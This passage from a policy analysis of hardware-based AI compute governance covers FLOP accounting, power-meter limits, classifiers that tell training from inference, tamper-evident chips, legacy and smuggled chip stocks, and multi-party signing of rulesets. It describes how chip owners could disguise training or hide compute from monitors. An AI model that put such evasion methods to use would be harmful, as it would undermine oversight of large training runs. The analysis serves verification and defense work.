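Receipts record data moving from chip to chip, but they cannot reveal a run whose data never reaches a device that someone checks. Petrie and colleagues also want owners to be able to prove that something has not happened, such as anyone training a model above some limit on a particular set of chips. This requires compute accounting, in which a verifier subtracts the work the owner can prove from the chips' full capacity and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run.

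The verifier has to check the permitted work as carefully as the training. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80 percent of a data center for inference and 20 percent for training, when the whole facility is working on one training run. On the reference cluster, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then pass as one of 2 × 10²⁵. To catch this, the verifier could rerun a random sample of the declared inference and compare the answers. Developers could also present one long run as several unrelated ones, so the verifier would have to check where each run got its starting weights.

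Busy chips rarely reach their advertised speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At full speed, the reference cluster could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Even if the owner proves a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier still has to confirm that the chips did not use the remaining capacity for a hidden run.

An electricity meter seems an obvious way to do this, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much it would help. The energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced. An owner can therefore do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. Leaving aside cooling and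 other overheads, the limit is:

hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

If a declared operation uses between 1 and 1.2 units of energy and a hidden one uses 0.5, the owner can hide 40 percent as many operations as it declares (0.2 ÷ 0.5). These figures are invented, but Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. They expressed the result as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

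| What the measurement represents | Hidden work as a share of capacity | Equivalent on the reference cluster over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Most that the meter alone could fail to exclude | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Least that a deliberately deceptive schedule could hide | 0.41 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Most that could stay hidden under the tightest extra restrictions | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations |

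The first share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. One of the restrictions behind the last row is that the verifier can rerun the declared work under conditions it has observed. Under these restrictions, the verifier could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the cluster, but not one just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The last column assumes that the reference chips behave like A100s, and all the results assume that the declared work took place.

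### Limiting the size of the cluster

A regulator could avoid counting FLOP by limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, as in the CNAS proposal for exported chips. Petrie and Aarne call such a group of chips a "fixed set".

The encryption between flexHEG devices could enforce the limit. In one version of the design, each device requests permission from an outside authority before sharing its key with the recipients on the operator's list. The authority's signed approval can include a limit on time or bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second). Network switches that do arithmetic on the data passing through them would also have to be flexHEG devices.

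A set of 256 chips running at the reference pace would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and would need 31 years to reach 10²⁶. The chips would not have to detect training. A company could still serve millions of users from many separate sets, as long as its model fit on 256 chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives this as an advantage of limits on cluster size, which would allow inference and small-scale training.

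The weakness is the slower connection to the outside, which the chips need to serve users. Suppose each set can send 1 gigabyte per second. A full copy of the 2-terabyte model would then take about 33 minutes to send. Ordinary training across two sets would be impossible, because the chips have to combine their results about once a second, but a method that combined them twice a day would work. The regulator would have to cut the limit to about 3.3 megabytes per second to make each copy take a week. That is enough to send 100,000 words every second, but far too little for a popular video service. Developers could also compress what they send, so the regulator would need an even lower limit.

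### Telling training from inference

A chip that could recognize training could at least distinguish a developer training a model from a company serving one to users. The two kinds of work differ physically. Both pass data forward through the model, but training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chip then updates the weights.

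Ansari's review found no systematic tests against disguised work. Since then, four studies have tried to detect these differences when an owner is hiding them.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own counters to record nine measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier, a program that learns categories from labeled examples, distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. If that rate held on a cluster of 29,000 chips that only served users, the classifier would wrongly label about 890 of them as training at any moment.

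Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and retraining the classifier to catch them. The hardest disguises came from an attacker who had studied how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of these when it had not seen the disguise before. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs, partly because the traffic between GPUs made the training easier to detect, but the largest machines had only eight GPUs. They also assume that the owner cannot falsify the counters or replace the monitoring software, which would require security features that do not yet exist in a proven form.

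An external sensor avoids relying on the chip's own reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a later chip in the same family as the H100. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

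Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and tested the classifier on each after training it on the other three. It caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth disguise mixed small updates into a stream of inference, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule specifically for detecting those updates raised the rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would stretch the 100-day run on the reference cluster to between 139 and about 323 days.

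Both experiments classify chips or small groups of chips. A large training run can also be recognized from the power use of the whole data center, which rises and falls about once a second because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program built to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Runs using the best disguise escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. In a small test on real hardware, the same disguise needed 93 percent more computing to train a model equally well.

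Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings in that study and had no measurements from a real data center to check the simulation against. They also note that if a data center is allowed to do some training, their method cannot be used to determine which run a rhythm belongs to or how large that run is. A limit that permits training up to 10²⁶ FLOP creates this situation.

In a November study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's supply current during permitted work and had a program flag anything that didn't match. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during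 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are impressive, but an alarm means only that the owner has not declared the work. The program was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during harmless non-AI computing. It also flagged a run that calculated updates but discarded them, leaving the model unchanged. Kimpson used one small model on one GPU and did not test the disguise that was hardest to detect in the earlier experiments. He also found that an owner who secretly trained a model while the verifier was recording the permitted work could blind the program without setting off an alarm.

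The experiments make it much more plausible that a monitor can recognize training on a chip, especially as the disguises are inefficient, but they do not show that a monitor can apply a compute limit to a run. Even if monitors correctly detected training on all 29,000 chips, the chips might be working on one run of 10²⁶ FLOP or on 29 unrelated runs of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each.

### Where a run begins and ends

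Receipts could distinguish those two cases, but only if it is clear what belongs to a run. Several ways of building AI systems make this harder to decide.

A developer can build a modular model by training several smaller models separately and joining them into a system that sends each question to the most suitable part. If each of ten parts used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each would be well under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they would use twice the limit. The devices could add up the receipts when the parts were joined. But the people who write the rule have to decide whether the result is one model, and whether the answer changes if the parts only send each other text.

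Widely distributed training splits one run among distant data centers. If ten sites each had 2,900 of the reference chips, each would perform only 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Ansari reports that classifiers become less accurate when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that delaying outside data by even a few seconds might hinder attempts to combine parallel runs. Such a delay would disrupt ordinary training but would hardly affect sites that exchanged results every few hours.

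Reinforcement learning includes inference as part of training. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program or person scores them, and the model's weights are updated to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are inference and can run on different chips from those that update the weights. If the attempts used 90 percent of the computation, counting only the operations on chips that updated weights would record a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as 10²⁵.

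Receipts would include most of the attempts, because the results go to the chips that update the weights. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that receipts may miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning for a model to learn from. A chip that discarded one attempt and sent the next would still report all its work, since its counter does not reset. But if every attempt on a chip failed and it sent nothing, its work would be missing from the total. As with the crashed runs in the imaginary treaty, someone has to decide whether this work should count.

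Receipts can also make a total too high. Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one. If the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its receipt would pass to the text and then to the small model, which would reach the limit before its own training began. To prevent this, the rule would need an exception for text from finished models, and a developer could try to use that exception for laundering.

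### A test for unaided chips

None of these studies measured whether devices can assign the right total to a particular run. A direct test would use several hundred linked chips, each with a device that kept receipts. One team would carry out runs of known size above and below a scaled-down limit, after recording which work counted toward each one. The runs would include ordinary training, reinforcement learning, modular models and training split between sites, with inference running at the same time. A separate team would disguise some of the runs. The devices would have to report each run's total from their own records, without the developer's declarations or an auditor's signature on outside data.

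The important result would be the error in each total. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, devices that overcounted by 12 percent would block a legal run of 9 × 10²⁵, and devices that undercounted by 10 percent would let an illegal run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ finish. If the errors stayed well below these levels even for disguised runs, chips could determine compliance unaided. If the devices needed declarations and audits to be that accurate, their totals would still be useful evidence, but the decision to stop a run would depend on people's judgments about what the developer had declared.

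## Tampering, legacy chips and the time needed to replace them

Even devices that counted perfectly could enforce a limit only on the chips that had them, and only while the devices stayed intact. An owner might alter a chip to bypass the rules. Legacy chips, which manufacturers sold before the devices existed, would lack them. Some factories might keep making chips without them, and smugglers might move chips out of regulators' reach.

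### Altered chips

With tamper evidence alone, an altered chip can run without limits until an inspector finds the broken seal and governments decide what to do. A tamper response would disable the chip at once.

Petrie and Aarne expect tamper evidence to be ready first. They estimate that engineers would need two to ten person-years to adapt existing methods, such as the seals and cameras inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, but it would be hard to open a large fraction of a data center's enclosures unnoticed.

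The best evidence that tamper responses work comes from small processors that protect cryptographic keys. In April 2025, four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. It is unknown how well the four would withstand an attack by a government.

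An AI chip is harder to seal. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid carry the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Hardware also fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops. If one enclosure held many chips, its designers would have to include spares or let technicians open it, and an owner could use a repair to disguise tampering.

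The closest protection on sale today is confidential computing, which isolates a customer's code and data from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia offers it on the H100, but Petrie and Aarne note that the company did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used physical access to a server to defeat the memory encryption in current Intel and AMD processors. They could also forge attestations, including some used to verify Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD replied that these products were not meant to protect against physical attacks.

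A chip's owner could carry out such an attack in private, so the result is a strong reason for rival states not to rely on today's attestation alone. It does not show that a purpose-built enclosure would fail.

### One broken chip or all of them

Ansari argues that altering thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a government. Petrie and Aarne are less sure. They think a state that openly broke a treaty might assign thousands of experts to the task. Its progress, they say, would depend on how much equipment, time and money each chip needed and how often attempts succeeded.

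Suppose one laboratory can free 20 chips a day. It would need 1,450 days, or about four years, to free the reference cluster's 29,000 chips, but 20 laboratories would need 73 days. If half the attempts destroyed the chip, the state would need 58,000 chips and twice as long. These rates are invented, and no published estimate exists for a flexHEG device. A firmware flaw shared by all the chips would make this chip-by-chip work unnecessary.

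Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model's weights, after which copies could run on any suitable hardware. A rule that keeps weights inside protected devices therefore needs much stronger enclosures than a limit on large training runs, because an owner would have to alter thousands of chips to break that limit.

Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture the more serious threat from governments, because one hidden weakness could affect every chip in a production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build an enclosure, one inside the other, so neither would have to trust the other's work. This might raise the cost of protection from 5 percent to 10 percent of a chip's price.

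They would also have inspectors pick about one in every 1,000 finished devices for detailed testing. If p is the share tested and n is the number of sabotaged devices, the chance of testing at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of discovering at least one sabotaged device is about 10 percent if there are 100 of them, 63 percent if there are 1,000, and practically 100 percent if there are 29,000. These figures assume that the test recognizes every sabotaged device it examines. The test also catches only devices that differ from the approved design, so if the design itself contains a flaw, every device that matches it will pass.

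### Chips sold before the rule

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the total at more than 15 million, based on company reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. In April, its *Changelog* (2026) described a correction of about 1 million as roughly 5 percent of the total, which implies about 20 million. *Largest AI Data Center* gives 20.2 million sold through 2025. These figures count chips sold, some of which may no longer work.

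Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024.

This growth would help a new rule, because unrestricted chips would soon become a small part of the total. Suppose every chip sold from January 2027 carried the mechanism, which is sooner than anyone could now manage. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13.3 million of that arrived during the year. Growth of 2.5 times would add 33.3 million in 2026, for a legacy stock of 53.3 million, and another 83.3 million in 2027. The share without the mechanism at the end of 2027 would be:

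53.3 ÷ (53.3 + 83.3) ≈ 39 percent

The table continues the calculation and adds two less favorable cases. It assumes that no chips are retired.

| Date | Sales grow 2.5 times a year | Sales stay at the 2026 level | Sales grow 2.5 times a year, but a tenth of new computing power lacks the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End of 2027 | 39% | 62% | 45% |
| End of 2028 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
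| End of 2029 | 6% | 35% | 16% |

In the last column, the share cannot fall below 10 percent, however long the rule lasts. Delay also increases the legacy stock, which would be about 137 million if the mechanism arrived in January 2028.

Even one-thousandth of the 53.3 million would be about 53,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 54 days at the reference pace. Aarne and Petrie are not very worried by this. They argue that whoever has the most computing power will keep building the most capable models and can use them to defend against weaker ones, so it is enough to govern the moving frontier. Ansari stresses that training a model of a given ability takes less computing every year, and cites research finding that models well below today's thresholds can pose significant risks. If a particular ability is dangerous no matter who else has it, the remaining legacy chips matter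 more each year.

Old chips will not disappear soon. Petrie and Aarne use Epoch's data to estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch, or later if growth slows. The chips would still work after leading developers moved on, and a secret project could buy the discarded ones.

### Smuggled, unregulated and consumer chips

Smuggling into China shows how many chips can evade existing export controls. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

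Later estimates are higher. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch put the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90 percent confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. If one owner could gather that many chips, they would be enough for almost 23 copies of the reference cluster.

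Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* cites a Financial Times investigation that found sales of that value in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

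Expiring licenses could deter smuggling, but they can't control chips made without the licensing mechanism. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nothing on existing devices could stop a country with its own chip factories from producing such chips. They propose registering factories and some manufacturing equipment, with random inspections. This is easier while few companies can make advanced chips. Ansari estimates that new factories and methods of training across many sites could erode this advantage by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

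Consumer chips would probably be left out on purpose. Nvidia's best gaming chips are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data center chips and may be better value, but Aarne and Petrie would exempt them. They doubt that enough exist to build a large secret cluster, and anyone who bought a large fraction of them would attract attention. Recalling the ones already in people's homes would also be impractical. Some malicious users could still run or modify smaller models on them.

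The exemption depends on training remaining difficult over slow connections. Aarne and Petrie think it will probably never be feasible to train a model that is very powerful for its time on large numbers of home computers. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than the 10¹²-weight example used earlier, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they do, the case for exempting consumer chips will weaken considerably.

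### Registries and missing chips

A registry records who owns each chip and, ideally, where it is. Inspectors need this information to choose which enclosures to examine, link a violation to an owner, and notice when someone is collecting legacy chips.

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of chips based on manufacturers' records. Concentrated ownership would help. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the remaining 29 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents is still 5.8 million, or 200 reference clusters. Governments could also make companies falsify their records, so Aarne and Petrie doubt a census could prove that no secret data center exists.

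Once a registry exists, an owner can try to cheat by reporting chips as lost or broken. Suppose the owner of the reference cluster has altered 290 of its chips, or 1 percent, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If the owner has altered only 29 chips, the chance is about 26 percent. It falls to zero if inspectors accept a claim that all the altered chips are lost. Chips often fail, so an owner can plausibly report a modest number of losses.

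Aarne and Petrie therefore want owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility that would destroy them. Each device could also record when it was switched off, and the owner would have to explain long gaps. Tamper-resistant cameras could watch the racks between visits. These measures would make false reports harder, but someone would still have to judge whether to believe an owner's explanation.

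A single inspection also gives little assurance that chips will stay where they are. CNAS describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Location checks could reveal such a move sooner.

### How long replacement would take

Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms shows that tools for human oversight are much more advanced than tools for automatic enforcement. Some mechanisms appear more than once below because their simpler versions are closer to use.

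| Ansari's rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' records; recognizing training when owners cooperate; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing rules that rely on reports |
| Near-term | Recognizing disguised training; identity checks on customers; software location checks; chip registries | Attestation with commercial security features | External limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking equipment |
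| Requires R&D | On-chip FLOP metering | Confidential computing strong enough for regulators; proof of how a model was trained; flexHEG claims; attestation that resists governments | Hardware off-switches; remote disabling; licenses enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Connection limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

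These ratings are one researcher's interpretation of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

Finishing a design is only part of the delay, because new chips then have to displace old ones.

| Source | Time to add the mechanism | Time to replace older chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne, built into new chips | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
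| Petrie and Aarne, firmware or parts added to existing chips | 2 to 4 years | Not needed for chips that receive it | 2 to 4 years |
| Ansari, citing CNAS's 2024 report | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years for wide use | About 6 to more than 8 years |

Petrie and Aarne count from when a manufacturer begins active work, so one that began in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The later date falls after Ansari's pessimistic estimate of when control over manufacturing will weaken. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster, but only if the parts fit easily and owners hand over their chips, which smugglers would not do.

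Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build by 2030. Nobody had manufactured the design by the time of Ansari's review, so many of those data centers will probably open with unrestricted chips.

### When a registry could be dropped

Aarne and Petrie name three conditions under which chips could enforce rules without a registry. The devices would have to be perfectly tamper-proof, the mechanism would have to block every violation, and chips without the mechanism would have to be no cause for concern. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first depend on flexHEGs.

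A red-team exercise, in which skilled attackers try to defeat a system on its designers' behalf, could test the first condition. A convincing exercise would give several independent teams, including laboratories from rival governments, the full design, several hundred finished devices and at least a year. Inspectors could check enclosures much less often if no team could unlock a device for less than the price of an unrestricted chip, and no method that worked on one device made the next one cheaper to unlock. This would apply at least to limits that an owner could break only with thousands of chips. The exercise would need repeating as tools improved. If a team found one flaw that unlocked every device, states would have to repair it before relying on the chips.

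No red-team result would remove the need to track legacy chips. A developer willing to wait a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) could reach 10²⁶ FLOP with surprisingly few:

10²⁶ ÷ [(4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷)] ≈ 7,900 chips

That is about 0.015 percent of the 53.3 million legacy chips in the worked example. For a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a registry would still be needed until owners had scrapped or converted almost all of those chips.

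The registry could eventually become less important if states raised the limit as computing grew. Suppose 1 percent of the legacy stock, or about 533,000 chips, stayed hidden in one project, and the limit started at 10²⁶ FLOP and grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. After about four and a half years, those chips would need more than a year to exceed the limit. States could then stop tracking legacy chips if they were confident that no more than 1 percent had gone missing and that growth had continued at the assumed rate. They would still have to inspect chip factories, because a new supply of unrestricted chips could again let a project exceed the limit within a year.

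## Who sets and revises the thresholds

Raising a limit by a factor of 2.5 every year would require a new decision every year, and governments that agreed on the first number might not agree on the second. They would also have to agree on which chips must carry the mechanism, which computations those chips block, and how long a ruleset lasts before it expires.

The holders of the signing keys decide what to block and for how long, because a flexHEG device accepts only rulesets they have signed, and each ruleset contains its own expiry date. They also have some control over which chips a rule affects. Aarne and Petrie warn that a ruleset could slow down one type of AI chip that a particular state relies on and leave other types alone. But rulesets don't affect chips that lack the mechanism, and a country with its own factories could start making such chips. Governments would therefore have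 to keep renegotiating which chips need the mechanism. The same major powers would probably hold the keys and lead those negotiations, so in practice they would decide what the rules block, how long they last and which chips they cover.

A draft treaty shows how much detail these choices involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China and enforced by human inspectors. Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. The draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic,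 whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching number formats.

### Five approvers

Aarne and Petrie suggest a simple arrangement in which major states or blocs approve the ruleset that chips enforce. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly, and all the approvers must sign any change to the rules. Each ruleset has an update lifetime, for example three months, after which the device locks down or falls back on a baseline ruleset unless the owner has installed a replacement. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current ruleset.

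Because a ruleset has a limited lifetime, owners can't avoid a new limit by never installing it, but they can delay until their current ruleset expires. An owner with three months left could ignore a new ruleset for that long, enough time for the reference cluster to perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps one month for the earliest firmware, so that designers can correct bugs quickly, and longer ones once it is stable. If AI later developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes, the approvers could shorten the lifetimes again.

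Suppose there are five approvers, A to E. E is a group of smaller states that share one signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest this arrangement to give such states a reason to join. The ruleset blocks training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Four approvers want to lower the limit to 3 × 10²⁵, but A refuses, so the limit stays where it is. When the three months run out, B, C and D can extend the old ruleset without A, so A alone can't shut down everyone's chips. But if B and C also refuse to extend it, the signatures of D and E are not enough and the rules lapse.

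The same reasoning works for any number of approvers. If there are n approvers and a measure needs m signatures, then r refusals leave n − r signatures. The measure fails once n − r is less than m, so:

refusals needed to block a measure = n − m + 1

A rule change needs all five signatures, so one refusal blocks it. An extension needs three, so it takes three refusals to block it.

If an extension needed only one of the five signatures, any approver could keep an outdated ruleset going alone. If it needed all five, any approver could demand concessions by threatening to let everyone's chips lock down. When an extension needs m of n signatures, it takes m approvers to extend the rules and n − m + 1 to block an extension. These numbers always add up to n + 1, or six in this example, so making it harder to keep outdated rules going makes it easier to block an extension.

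Some people might want a single approver to have that much power. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that AI development affects the whole world and should continue only with the consent of every major power. They think this would be more feasible if a lapse stopped only the chips used for research and let those serving the public keep running under a baseline ruleset.

Adding approvers makes it harder for a few governments to abuse the system, but it also slows every decision. Aarne and Petrie point out that a new restriction needs the consent of even the approver least worried about the risk. The most cautious approver can likewise block any attempt to loosen a rule. The first threshold they agree on may therefore last much longer than anyone intended.

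### Votes instead of vetoes

The approvers could instead vote. Petrie and Aarne describe devices that accept an update if any k of n parties sign it. States could have different numbers of votes, and even a large company might have enough leverage to negotiate one. In such a system, n is the total number of votes and k is the number an update needs. A state with v votes can block an update only if the remaining n − v votes fall short of k, so it needs:

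v = n − k + 1

Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed for a veto at n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number an update needs. This is one vote too few. If five states have one vote each and an update needs four, it takes two states to block it, because four can pass it without the fifth. Their formula would give every state a veto. With 100 votes and a requirement of 67, a state needs 34 votes for a veto, because 33 would leave the others with exactly 67.

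Aarne and Petrie fear that a coalition with enough votes could write rules to punish a rival or make a leading AI developer share its technology. They therefore expect each major state to insist on a veto. The United States has one in the International Monetary Fund, where it holds about 16.5 percent of the votes and the most important decisions need 85 percent. A state might still accept majority rule if it could not tell whether it would be in the coalition or be its target.

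Voting also puts a state's key at risk. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change who signs later updates. If four of five signatures were enough, four states could remove the fifth state's key, and its chips would then be subject to rules it had no part in making. A unanimity rule prevents this, but if one approver lost its private key, nobody could change the rules again, even to replace that key.

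Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different changes. Rewriting the whole system might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a fixed range. For example, the five approvers could agree unanimously that any three of them may set the training limit anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Secret double signing

Approvers could use extensions to cheat. Suppose all five approvers agree, based on new evidence, to lower the limit to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and they sign the new ruleset. A, B and C then secretly sign an extension of the old one and install it in a few of their data centers. Chips running the extension can't detect that a newer ruleset exists, so they keep allowing runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP.

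Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies. The first is to require four signatures for an extension. More approvers would then have to join the plot, but two refusals would be enough to let the rules lapse. The other two are to have chips attest to their firmware version and refuse to return to an older one, although a state could still hide some chips by reporting them lost.

The third remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor. The processor would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two rulesets for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. But an approver might keep another copy of its key. Aarne and Petrie say that proving someone had not signed an update would probably require evidence from every device that held the key.

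### Rules about later rules

States might accept majority voting more readily if some rules could never be adopted. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise ban on rulesets that favor or harm particular states. For example, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP for every developer in the world would restrict only the few countries whose developers train larger models, even though it sounds neutral.

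A ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter, would be easier to build. Designers could leave out forced updates, so owners would install a new ruleset only if it allowed them to do more. This would protect owners from unwelcome rules, but nobody could make them install a security fix or accept a new restriction, even if a new danger appeared.

Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit the period after a major AI accident, when governments might agree that the danger is real but not know its extent. The first ruleset would ban all work above a moderate FLOP limit, and later updates would add exceptions for work known to be safe. The restricted chips could go first to data centers that run only approved models. Researchers would switch to the chips gradually after a pause in frontier development.

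### Why a fixed limit drifts

A FLOP limit becomes less strict over time even if nobody changes it. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they can build an equally capable model with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, keeping the permitted capability constant for t years requires:

new limit = old limit ÷ gᵗ

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years of threefold annual improvement, or to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ if the annual improvement were sixfold.

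Estimates of the rate vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an improvement of about 2.8 times a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, compared models across many tests and found a rate higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

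| Efficiency gain per year | Limit needed after two years | Time the reference cluster would need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 31 days |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 days |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 days |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 days |

A low compute limit may go out of date more slowly than a high one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the improvement in algorithms came from methods that save more computing in larger runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly.

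As efficiency improves, an approver can loosen a fixed compute limit without persuading anyone, simply by vetoing cuts to it. Suppose A refuses every cut for two years while the others keep extending the old ruleset. The limit is still 10²⁶ FLOP, but if efficiency triples each year, it now permits models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ at the start. The approvers could prevent this by signing a falling limit in advance, such as one that drops by 24 percent every three months. A would then need everyone else's consent to stop the decline. But if efficiency improved more slowly than they had assumed, the limit would become too strict, and a single approver could block the correction.

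The three approvers could offset drift by lowering the limit within the adjustable range described above, until the limit reached the bottom of the range at 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take about 25 months with threefold improvement and about 15 months with sixfold improvement.

Under a ratchet, nobody could lower the limit, so it would have to start low enough to allow for years of progress. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit models as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP models after about 4.2 years, or after 2.6 years if efficiency improved sixfold each year.

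Someone also has to measure the drift, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts do this with a broad set of capability tests and regularly revise the limit. If a developer matched the previous best results with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP where others had needed 10²⁶, the panel could cut the limit by 60 percent. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The panel could react only after a developer had trained such a model, and it would have to decide which tests mattered.

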